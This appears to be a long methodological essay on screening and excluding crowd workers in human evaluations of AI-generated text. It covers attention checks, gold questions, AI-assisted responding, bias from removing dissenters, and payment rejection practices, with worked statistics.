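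| Rule | A guesser passes | A careful worker fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 1.6% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 8.1% |

Requiring at least four correct answers out of five stops guessers exactly as well as requiring three out of three, and it fails less than a third as many careful workers. However, each worker has to answer two more questions.

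The choice of rule also depends on how many workers are guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers guess and the other 900 are careful. Under the three-out-of-three rule, about 98 guessers fail, but so do 244 careful workers, so seven in ten of those who fail are careful workers. Under the two-out-of-three rule, 84 guessers and 25 careful workers fail. The 16 guessers who pass make up less than 2% of all workers who pass. The two-out-of-three rule is therefore better for most studies, especially if workers who fail the check are not paid.

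These figures assume that a careful worker's mistakes are independent, but one badly worded question can mislead most careful workers. If half of all workers miss the same question and do well on the others, the researcher should drop that question.

*CxMP* (2026), a test of how well language models understand grammatical constructions, asked 168 Prolific workers to choose the more plausible of two continuations of a sentence. It used the strict rule, keeping only workers who passed all three checks: a question about subject–verb agreement, a scrambled sentence to spot and an instruction to follow. Three workers judged each item, and the majority chose the intended continuation 97% of the time. For one construction, the conative (as in "she kicked at the ball"), the majority did so on only 68% of items, and all three workers agreed on only 45%. The screening was the same for every construction,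 so the lower figures are probably due to subtle or flawed items rather than inattentive workers.

### Realistic gold questions and instructed ones

An instructed question is easy to recognise, so a worker can obey it and click at random everywhere else. Gold questions look like ordinary work, and in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes them better at separating good annotators from bad ones.

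The researchers recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and gave each of them nine pairs of AI answers to dubious requests, such as how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The annotators chose the safer answer in each pair. Seven pairs were ordinary and two were checks. For half the annotators, the checks were realistic gold questions. The researchers chose the two pairs on which a reward model (a model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer) was most certain. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line that said which response to select. Annotators in both groups earned a bonus worth half the base pay if they got both checks right.

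The seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

| Type of check | Accuracy of annotators who passed | Accuracy of annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic gold questions are more effective. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with 45 annotators per group and seven ordinary pairs each, the standard error of that difference is roughly estimated to be at least five points. The difference could easily be due to chance.

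The instructed questions also had a flaw that could have affected the result. The researchers added the instruction to the end of the user's request, where an annotator might mistake it for part of the text being judged. In at least one pair, the instruction was to select the more harmful answer, so an annotator who read both answers and picked the safer one, as the task required, would have failed the check.

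Annotators who missed a realistic gold question were still right on 81% of ordinary pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them guessed on every pair and the rest were as accurate as the annotators who passed, only about a quarter were guessing, and excluding the whole group would discard mostly good work.

Two gold questions are too few to judge anyone by, and Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. They reach this view through a mathematical model in which a company can't see how hard an annotator works and pays a bonus to those who score well enough on the gold questions. If effort were fixed, adding gold questions would make wrong verdicts exponentially rarer. But annotators who know that the test has become more reliable can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, which makes the verdict uncertain again. To hold effort at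 the desired level, the company has to accept that the variance of the pass-or-fail verdict may shrink only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 gold questions to 100 then reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. In a study where each worker judges three articles, even ten gold questions would be out of the question.

The model also implies that gold questions should have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work, which is useful guidance for any study. Liu and colleagues give an example with no clear answer, a pair of long, similar responses about the history of the bed. A worker's choice between them doesn't show whether the worker read either one.

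A study that rates text on several dimensions needs gold questions for each one. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether AI judges favour their own output, used examples that its researchers wrote to deserve a low rating on a particular dimension. They removed annotators who repeatedly failed these checks and had others redo the work. Accuracy on the checks in the final data was over 97%, but removing the people who failed would have raised that figure whatever the quality of the other ratings.

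For the swimming pool article, the researcher could make a gold question on conciseness by pairing A's summary with a repetitive copy of it. A good gold question on informativeness would pair a short summary that includes the vote, the date and the cost with a long one that contains little information. Workers who always prefer the longer text would fail this question, even though an instructed question or a comprehension check would not detect the problem.

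### Screening workers in advance

The best-known tests of screening for text evaluation date from 2020 to 2022. Their pass rates are still useful for comparing methods, but not for predicting pass rates in a 2026 study, because they come from the crowds of that time.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues wanted a pool of workers who could rate summaries reliably. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. In the first stage, workers read definitions and examples of six dimensions, explained the task in their own words, and then gave three summaries a yes or no on each dimension. The last summary came with an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. In the second stage, which took about an hour, they rated 40 summaries on how well each captured the important content.

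| Stage | Workers left | Share of the original 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 200 | 100% |
| Passed the instructed question | 138 | 69% |
| Made at most one mistake in the first stage | 26 | 13% |
| Finished the second stage | 12 | 6% |

The 6% of workers who completed the screening were not necessarily the only competent ones. The first stage had 18 yes-or-no answers, which the researchers compared with their own. A worker with a 90% chance of agreeing with them on each answer would have a 55% chance of making two or more mistakes, and so failing. By the researchers' figures, this stage also paid only about $2 an hour, which can't have encouraged workers to take care. Seven of the 26 people who passed never took up the second stage, which they only had to finish to qualify. The screening cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who qualified.

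The screening produced much higher agreement. Eight of the 12 finished a new task, in which they scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for the 276 unscreened workers. Filtering the unscreened workers afterwards by their MACE scores raised alpha to 0.38 but discarded four fifths of them.

The researchers then checked whether the agreement meant the workers were right by comparing their scores with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions. The rank correlation for the screened workers was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). The interval is compatible with anything from strong disagreement with the experts to fairly good agreement, so the test didn't show that the screened workers were right.

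The screened workers may have agreed with each other because they shared a mistake. Workers recruited separately through CloudResearch, a company that vets participants, also had high agreement, and their scores correlated significantly with those of the screened workers. But their correlation with the experts was only 0.08. Both groups could have used the same shortcut, such as counting matching words. The experts' scores don't seem to have been arbitrary, because GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with them. The intervals are wide, though, so a shared shortcut is only a possibility.

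Passing a screen also doesn't guarantee later effort. One worker who had passed the first stage submitted most of the second-stage ratings in less time than it takes to read the articles. Excluding this worker raised alpha on that task from 0.40 to 0.45. This is a good reason to use gold questions during the main task as well as a qualification test before it.

Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) used a more forgiving test in *RANKGEN*. They needed people to compare the choices of RankGen, a model that picks the best continuation of a passage, with those of a standard method. They avoided Mechanical Turk workers because of earlier reports of poor quality, and recruited mostly English teachers and writers through Upwork. Candidates earned $10 for a test of 20 pairs, each made up of the true continuation of a passage and a text from elsewhere in the same document. About half reached the 80%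 pass mark.

A test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 16 allows four mistakes. Someone who guesses passes 0.6% of the time, while someone who is right on 90% of pairs fails 4% of the time. Lv and colleagues chose the same length and pass mark for their annotators in 2026. True continuations are also a convenient source of test questions because the right answer is known.

The qualification test may have slightly favoured RankGen. Krishna and colleagues trained the model to tell true continuations from other passages in the same document, then admitted only annotators who were good at the same task. Those annotators preferred RankGen's texts in 74.5% of comparisons. Most careful readers can spot a true continuation, so the effect was probably small. Still, a qualification test can select annotators who share the researchers' idea of quality.

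Removing workers who fail a check may change agreement between annotations very little. In an earlier study, *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), 200 Mechanical Turk workers read passages that began with human writing and switched to machine writing, and tried to spot the sentence where the switch happened. One passage in ten contained an instruction to answer "human-written" at every step. About 25% of the workers failed this check. Removing them cut the data from 3,244 annotations to 1,848, but the share of paired annotations that matched on the exact sentence rose only from 18.3% to 18.6%.

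In the *Needle in a Haystack* study, excluding people who failed the instructed question had a much larger effect, raising average alpha in the first stage from 0.25 to 0.41. The difference is probably due to the task. Spotting the switch was so hard that even workers who passed the check found the exact sentence only 16% of the time, and careful workers who can't tell the answer agree with each other about as rarely as careless ones do.

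### When most workers fail

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had 124 Prolific workers mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions. The workers were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and the team had run three pilot studies to improve the guidelines. Each worker saw eight ordinary descriptions and two checks with planted errors, one of which advertised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks, even though doing so earned a bonus that raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

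The failure rate is so high that the task is as likely a cause as the workers. They had to search long hotel texts for errors, mark the exact words and choose a type for each error. When the company's experts checked a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error. The team suspects that workers marked anything they couldn't quickly find in the source. In an earlier round, other workers only had to say whether a description contained errors and of which kind, and roughly two thirds of the judgements came from people who passed a similar check. Choosing between two summaries is closer to this simpler task.

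Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. One study cannot support so broad a conclusion, but a researcher whose pilot has a 24% pass rate should redesign the task before blaming the workers. The team also found that two AI models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the simple check that most of the workers failed.

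### Did a person answer?

All these checks were designed to separate careful people from careless ones. AI agents, language models that can operate a web browser without help, can now pass nearly all of them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that careful and coherent answers are no longer reliable evidence of good data. It is less clear how often agents take part in real studies.

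The largest measurement comes from Prolific. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in 2026 and flagged 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which gives the Mechanical Turk figure as 16%, reports that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. AI chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents were therefore probably old-fashioned scripted bots, which a decent comprehension check would catch.

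Before the study, the team tested its detector on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and it made no mistakes. A perfect score on 124 people is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the low rates outside Mechanical Turk could all be false alarms. The perfect score on agents is less reassuring because it covers five systems that the researchers chose themselves, and other systems might behave differently.

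Prolific has an interest in the result, since it competes with Mechanical Turk and advertises its participants as human. It funded the study and built the detector. Lead author Andrew Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't made the detector available.

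Westwood started much of the debate with a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, which called language models a potential existential threat to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the paper and its follow-ups confuse three cases: a person using AI to help with some answers, an agent completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent operating on a platform as a participant without any human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need a believable history and have to avoid the platform's monitoring. They add that the central claims are impossible to check because Westwood withheld the code.

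PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors published it themselves. They declare that Gordon, also a co-author of this reply, works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company. Their distinction is sound regardless of these ties, but it concerns what Westwood proved and does not show that agents are rare. Each side also fairly complains that the other keeps its main tool private.

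A second measurement found far more signs of AI use. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested participants on seven platforms with its own set of AI detection tests. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Part of this gap may come from online participants who rushed and failed without using AI, since people probably take more care when a researcher is watching them.

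In their own statements, the platforms all suggest otherwise. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, argues in an open letter that some of the alarm has outpaced the evidence. CloudResearch puts the share of agents on its platform at under 0.1%, though it expects capable agents to become cheaper and easier to use. According to the 2026 review, nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against people trying to get past them.

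Both camps' results imply that platform choice matters a great deal. Researchers have good reason to avoid Mechanical Turk, which did badly even in the study that found few problems on other platforms. Low rates are plausible for Prolific and similar platforms, but the evidence for them comes mostly from companies that sell access to participants. Any figure may also go out of date quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that it would be hard to forecast even the next couple of months with confidence.

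### AI help with writing

Much more often, people take part themselves and use AI for the questions that need a written answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and tab switching. They found no browser agents, but suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, it disappeared in the group asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data.

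Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, whether to write the whole answer or only to fix its grammar. The suspected answers were longer and more detailed than the others. The researchers could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI, so the percentages are estimates.

Estimates of chatbot use on Prolific depend on how it is defined. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. Copying is weak evidence of chatbot use, because people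 also copy text to translate it or look something up. In the main study, which blocked copying and pasting and added other protections, only 4.7% tried to do either.

These figures matter for pairwise studies that ask workers to explain their choices, as Lv and colleagues did. A fluent explanation used to be good evidence that a worker had read both texts, but it is now much weaker evidence. The figures don't measure how many workers let AI choose between the texts, however. Workers who want to save time have less reason to consult a chatbot than to click at random, which takes no effort, though those who fear failing a check have more reason to consult one.

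### AI help with choosing

If workers get their choices from AI, the labels can look better while becoming less useful. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) openly showed AI suggestions to some of their 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and changed their labels. Language models scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated them against those labels. Workers who secretly followed AI advice would likewise raise the scores of AI judges, and the test would then partly measure agreement between AI outputs.

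A click has no writing style to analyse, so researchers have to look for signs of AI use in patterns across many answers. Simple agreement is a poor guide because two workers who copy the same chatbot agree on nearly everything and look like the best in the study. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that measures only the agreement that AI use doesn't account for, without needing to know the correct answers.

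First, the researcher has an AI model judge the same pairs of texts and sorts them by its answer. All the pairs for which the AI chose A go into one group and all those for which it chose B into another. Then, within each group, the researcher compares two workers:

score = how often they agree on the same pair − how often their answers match on two different pairs

Suppose two honest workers each choose A on 60% of the pairs in the group where the AI chose A. If their choices did not depend on the texts, they would match on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. They actually match on 70%, because they noticed some of the same things in the texts, so they score 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. Now suppose the first worker copies the AI, and so always chooses A in this group. The second worker still chooses A 60% of the time, so the two match 60% of the time whether they judge the same pair or different ones, and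 the score is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. A worker who clicks at random or always picks the same model also scores about zero.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, labeled by Prolific workers who each supplied about 180 labels. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

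| Method | Average AUC | AUC at the bottom tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Same score without sorting by the AI's answer | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement only where workers differ from the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Score within groups sorted by the AI's answer | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst trials, the older methods did worse than chance, ranking cheaters above real workers. The new method did much better, but an AUC of 0.85 still means that a cheater outranks a real worker in 15% of pairs, which is too often to justify refusing to pay anyone. The scores would be better used to decide whose work to recheck, or to judge the quality of a whole dataset.

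The simulated cheaters were also easy to detect, since the AI cheaters copied every answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues show that someone who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the AI's answer can sometimes avoid detection. The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the cheaters, but the researcher can only guess which model that is. It also needs many answers per worker. Workers in this dataset gave 180 each, far more than most crowd workers give, and the score for someone who judged three articles would be almost pure noise.

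Its central assumption may also hold less well for newer models. Honest workers score well only if they share some judgement that the AI lacks, and the researchers confirmed this with GPT-4 and other models that are now old. If a newer model predicts people's choices more closely, honest workers share less judgement that it lacks, and their scores move towards those of the people who copied.

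## What rejecting and replacing annotations does to the data

The invented study needs 300 responses, three for each of 100 news articles. Suppose a quarter of responses fail the comprehension check, and the researcher replaces each failed one with a response from a new worker. The first 300 submissions leave about 75 gaps. About 19 of the 75 replacements also fail, then about 5 of the next 19 and 1 of the next 5. The study therefore needs about 300 / 0.75 = 400 submissions. The actual number could easily be 20 higher or lower by chance, so it is sensible to budget for about 425.

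On Prolific, researchers review each submission, and the platform automatically approves any still unreviewed after 21 days. If a researcher rejects a submission while the study is still running, a place automatically opens for another worker, according to Prolific's *Submissions guide*. A place also reopens when a worker returns a submission, which means withdrawing it and giving up the payment. A researcher who approves a submission but excludes it from the analysis has to pay for an extra place to replace it.

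At $0.60 for three minutes' work, the 100 failed responses cost somebody $60 whichever option the researcher chooses.

| Treatment of the 100 failed responses | Researcher pays | Workers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, pay and exclude | $240 | Nothing |
| Reject without pay | $180 | $60 for five hours of work |

In both cases, a paper can truthfully report 300 responses, three per article, just as it could if every worker had passed the first time. A reader who sees only the final table can't tell whether the check removed nobody or a quarter of the workers.

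Other researchers can rarely examine the removed responses. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for testing spam filters and found only two that had several annotators per question and still included the responses of known spammers.

### One answer, one worker or one article

On article 17, the third worker named the petition instead of the filter pipes. The researcher can discard this worker's two answers on article 17, everything the worker submitted, or the whole article.

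Discarding the two answers loses the least data, but it makes the panels differ between articles. If half of workers pass the check on one article, the researcher needs about six submissions to get three usable ones. If 90% pass on another, three or four are enough. Articles with hard checks are therefore judged by better readers, who may prefer a different kind of summary.

Discarding all of a worker's output makes sense when a failure is good evidence about the rest of the work. *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2022) describes workers who answered correctly at first and then began to choose arbitrary labels. These workers were few, but they could complete up to half of all the tasks. One failed check is much weaker evidence, because a careful worker who passes each check 95% of the time and judges 20 articles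 with one check each has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Discarding whole items changes what the study is about. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, and dropped posts on which fewer than five agreed. The paper's reason is that such posts are ambiguous, which is plausible, but dropping them excludes some of what people post on Reddit. In the invented study, keeping only the articles on which all three workers agreed about informativeness would raise Krippendorff's alpha from 0.37 to 1, but would leave only 53 articles, probably those whose summaries differ most obviously.

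### Removing people who disagree

A comprehension check ignores which summary a worker preferred, but a rule that removes workers for disagreeing with the majority depends on that preference and can itself create the agreement found in the final data.

Suppose 100 careful workers compare a short text with a long one, and 60 prefer the short one. Two workers picked at random agree about half the time. If the researcher assumes that the 40 dissenters were careless and removes them, support for the short text rises from 60% to 100% and agreement becomes perfect, although the texts haven't changed. If the researcher replaces dissenters until 100 workers remain, the study needs about 167 workers (100 / 0.6), but the final table includes only the 100 who prefer the short text.

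Milder rules have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose 100 workers judge the same ten pairs, and each chooses the shorter text with probability 0.6, so that they differ only by chance. Removing everyone who sided with the majority on fewer than five pairs excludes about 17 workers and raises support for the shorter texts from 60% to about 65%.

Removing dissenting votes changes a comparison of two models less when those votes are spread over both. In the invented study, 47 votes on informativeness were outvoted two to one, 28 of them for A and 19 for B. Removing them would raise B's share of the votes only from 55% to 58%, but alpha would again rise to 1.

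The largest recent example concerns images rather than text. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate AI-generated pictures of people wearing particular clothes as unnatural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or natural. The researchers kept 38% of the annotations, and average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

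| Stage | Rule for removal | Annotations left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | None | 1,149,144 |
| Annotators | Failed the check questions, gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60% | 480,412 |
| Questionnaires | Alpha of 0.4 or less | 431,800 |

The check questions had unambiguous answers, so they did not depend on anyone's taste. The other rules did. A strict rater who honestly finds nearly every picture unnatural will break the 80% limit. The limit on disagreement is fairly lenient, since someone who guesses among three options disagrees with the majority about 67% of the time. The last rule guarantees an average alpha above 0.4 however good or bad the ratings are. (Hirakawa and colleagues report that 94.5% of the remaining questionnaires exceed 0.4, which is odd, because by their own rule all of them should.)

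At the first stage, 58% of the crowd's annotations were rejected, so the crowd probably did contain many careless people, and part of the rise in alpha is likely to be real. But Hirakawa and colleagues give only one total for the three annotator rules, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from removing honest dissent.

A clearer question can raise agreement between annotators, and so can removing people who click at random. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of how researchers label data, therefore goes too far in arguing that high agreement scores require eliminating annotators who differ. Its concern is better founded for filters that rely on agreement alone. Fleisig and colleagues found that the spammers who stood out in their data tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random. If that answer is also the most common one, the spammer often agrees with the majority,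 so the filter keeps the spammer and removes a careful person with unusual views. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

A rejection rule can also influence answers before anyone applies it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers which of several writers, some of them AI models, was better at fiction. They warned in the instructions that they would reject work if "your answers are unusually different from other survey respondents". They do not list unusual answers among their reasons for excluding anyone, but the workers couldn't have known that. Someone who preferred an unpopular writer had a financial reason to answer as they thought others would.

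Keeping careless workers also distorts the data, but more predictably. Their guesses understate a lead, while removing dissenters tends to exaggerate it. If a quarter of workers guess and the rest choose B 60% of the time, B receives 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 57.5% of the votes. Detecting a 57.5% preference takes nearly 80% more items than detecting a 60% one. Keeping everyone doesn't protect minority opinions either. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, estimates of what a minority of annotators really thought became less accurate as spam increased.

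### When a neutral check changes the panel

A check that ignores preferences can still change the result if the people who fail it have different tastes from those who pass. Suppose the 400 submissions in the invented study come from these workers:

| Workers | Submissions | Pass the check | Prefer the shorter summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language English speakers | 300 | 240 (80%) | 50% |
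| Second-language English speakers | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80% |

Over all 400 submissions, support for the shorter summary is 57.5%. Among the 300 that pass, it is 56%, because the share of second-language speakers has fallen from 25% to 20%. The change follows a general formula:

change in support = (K − S × P) / S

Here S is the share of submissions the researcher keeps, P is the support for the shorter text before filtering, and K is the share of all submissions that the researcher keeps and that prefer the shorter text. If passing and preference were unrelated, K would equal S × P and filtering would not change the support. In this example K is 0.42, so support changes by (0.42 − 0.75 × 0.575) / 0.75 = −0.015, a drop of 1.5 points. For the rule that removes all dissenters, the change is (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.4, a rise of 40 points.

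Whether the 1.5 points are an error depends on whom the summaries are for. The check selects the right judges if the summaries are for people who can follow the article, but if they are for everyone who reads the news in English, it removes some of the struggling readers who most need a good summary. Time limits raise the same problem for slow readers. Faunalytics, a research nonprofit, warns that people with low reading comprehension may fail comprehension checks, and advises using them only alongside other checks.

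*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries chose the best of four AI answers in 233,319 comparisons. Before the main task, each annotator completed ten practice conversations. About 9% of the practice tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. For example, the answers to a request for a school science essay might be one essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave.

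Annotators also had to justify their choices in writing, and trained auditors rated samples of the justifications as high, medium or low quality. In the main phase, the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor justifications, pasted text or seemed to have used AI to write their justifications. It removed more than 350 annotators in all, roughly one in ten.

None of these rules penalised anyone for preferring the wrong answer, and the instructions asked for personal opinions. But all justifications had to be in English so that the auditors could read them, even when the conversations were in Hindi, French, Italian or Portuguese. The labelling company also screened for some knowledge of English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by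 video call, and some never finished. The team ran a second round of recruitment to reach under-represented groups and published a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing corrects the number of older people in the data, but the opinions of those who gave up on the software are still missing.

### Looking for carelessness directly

In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested a way to find unreliable workers without comparing them with each other. They asked 60 people to compare two versions of the image generator DALL-E, one given normal prompts and the other given the same words in scrambled order, so "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Each person estimated the chance that the first version was better and, separately, the chance that the second was. The two estimates should add up to 100%.

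The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110% on any of four comparisons. This rule, together with exclusions for language and repeat submissions, left 29 of the 60 people. The normal prompts led with everyone included, and their lead grew after the exclusions. The researchers published both results, so readers can see that the exclusions did not decide the winner, but the larger lead describes only the remaining people, who were more certain of their preferences. The rule also doesn't catch totals that are too low, so someone who answered 40% both times would pass.

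The GENIE system pays crowd workers to score AI-written text for public leaderboards and includes test questions among their tasks. Some test questions show a known good answer, while others show an answer taken from a different question, which looks fine at a glance but is wrong. A statistical model uses the results to estimate the probability that a worker is unreliable.

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that 5% of workers are unreliable and get 25% of test questions right, while the others get 97% right. A worker who gets one of three right then has an 89% probability of being unreliable. For a worker who gets two of six right, which is the same success rate, the probability is 99.9%. Khashabi and colleagues flag a worker only once this probability reaches 99%, so only the first worker would continue.

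The method is cautious, so it is slow to flag unreliable workers. In simulations, one version of the model never flagged a reliable worker. It flagged all the unreliable workers who had answered at least 15 test questions, but only 12% of those who had answered fewer than five. A version that started with weaker assumptions flagged 85% of the unreliable workers with fewer than five answers, but about a third of the workers it flagged at that stage were reliable. When the team used GENIE to evaluate German-to-English translations, they reviewed the test results by hand and removed five of 88 annotators.

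Pairwise comparisons allow another check, because some workers favour one side of the screen. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, describe each choice by the equation

preference for the left option = (score of left − score of right) + γ + chance

where γ is the worker's personal pull towards the left. It is zero for a careful worker, negative for someone who favours the right, and large for someone who always clicks left.

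It is hard to decide how large γ must be before the researcher acts. With 346 workers, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 17 careful people. Xu and colleagues therefore add an artificial twin for each worker's γ, built to have the same statistical relationships to the rest of the data but no real effect. If many twins exceed a threshold, that threshold probably flags many careful workers too. They set the threshold so that about 10% of the flagged workers should be false alarms. In simulations with 50 biased workers among 150, the method found 48 to 50 of them on average, and between 10% and 13% of the workers it flagged were false alarms.

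Counting clicks alone would be less accurate. In a dataset where people chose the more difficult of two documents, two workers clicked left all six times. One matched the overall ranking five times and the other three times, and the method flagged only the second. This is reasonable, since the more difficult documents may have happened to appear on the left for the first worker. But the method therefore depends partly on agreement with others, and six answers are very little evidence.

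In another dataset, about image quality, 13 of the flagged workers had always clicked the same side, and for all 13 it was the left. The website had preselected the left button, so removing that default would have been a better fix than removing the workers.

An annotator's preference for one side is evidence of carelessness only if the software randomises the positions. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers, excluded annotators who overwhelmingly favoured one of four options, including one who chose B on 5,540 of 7,644 questions. If B was the right answer more often than the other options, a careful annotator would have favoured it too.

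### Whether to withhold payment

Researchers can make all of these exclusions and still pay every worker. The argument for refusing payment is that it discourages cheating. If nobody ever lost pay, a worker who clicked through a three-minute, $0.60 task in 20 seconds would earn $108 an hour, while a careful one would earn $12. Researchers can also spend the money saved on replacement annotations.

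However, the researcher who judges the work also saves money by rejecting it. The checks make mistakes too, and a strict one can fail more workers who were careful than workers who guessed. A bonus for passing creates much of the same incentive without withholding anyone's basic pay.

Rejected workers also lose access to later work. The best-documented case is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on September 30, 2026. Researchers there decided alone whether to approve and pay for work, and Amazon did not intervene in disputes. *Brexit Means Brexit* admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98%, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky required more than 98%. If a worker had 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one researcher then rejected a batch of 50, the worker's approval rate would fall to 95.2%. The worker would need another 1,450 approved tasks, without a single rejection,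 to get back to 98%.

Turkopticon, a workers' organisation, suggested in its petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections* that only the first ten rejections a day should count when a researcher rejects everything. Under that rule, the worker in this example would have kept an approval rate of 99%.

Workers evidently cared about this risk. *Taking A HIT* (2016) collected 1,092 comments from Mechanical Turk workers about the platform's terms, and 437 of them concerned rejected work. These counts reflect the concerns of the workers who commented and don't measure how often researchers rejected work unfairly. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* lists cases in which researchers rejected work after making an error themselves, or gave no reason beyond "Wrong Answer". The letter gives only the workers' side, but the platform had no process that could have settled these cases. Kauffman (2026),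 in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the platform full time in 2015 after a serious illness, with no meaningful choice about accepting low pay. For someone in that position, a lower approval rate could reduce income for months.

Approval filters also let one researcher's decisions affect other researchers' data. If earlier researchers rejected workers for unusual answers, a filter requiring a 98% approval rate selects workers who have learned to give the usual ones.

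Rejecting annotations can also harm researchers. CloudResearch warned those who rejected a lot of work on Mechanical Turk that workers share information about them on several websites.

Prolific's rules are stricter. Its guides, including *Why do you need checks in your study?*, rule out several common reasons for rejection.

| What went wrong | Can the researcher reject the work on Prolific? |
|---|---|
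| Failed attention checks | Yes, after one failure in a study under five minutes, or two in a longer one |
| Failed a comprehension check | No. The worker gets two attempts and is then asked to return the submission |
| Finished exceptionally fast | Yes, if the time is three standard deviations below the mean |
| Worked slowly | No |
| Scored below the researcher's own accuracy threshold | No. The researcher must pay but can exclude the data |

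Under the speed rule, if workers take three minutes on average with a standard deviation of one minute, the cut-off is zero, so nobody can be rejected for being too fast. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* adds that every study has a default limit on rejections, and that each rejection lowers the worker's score and could keep them out of later studies.

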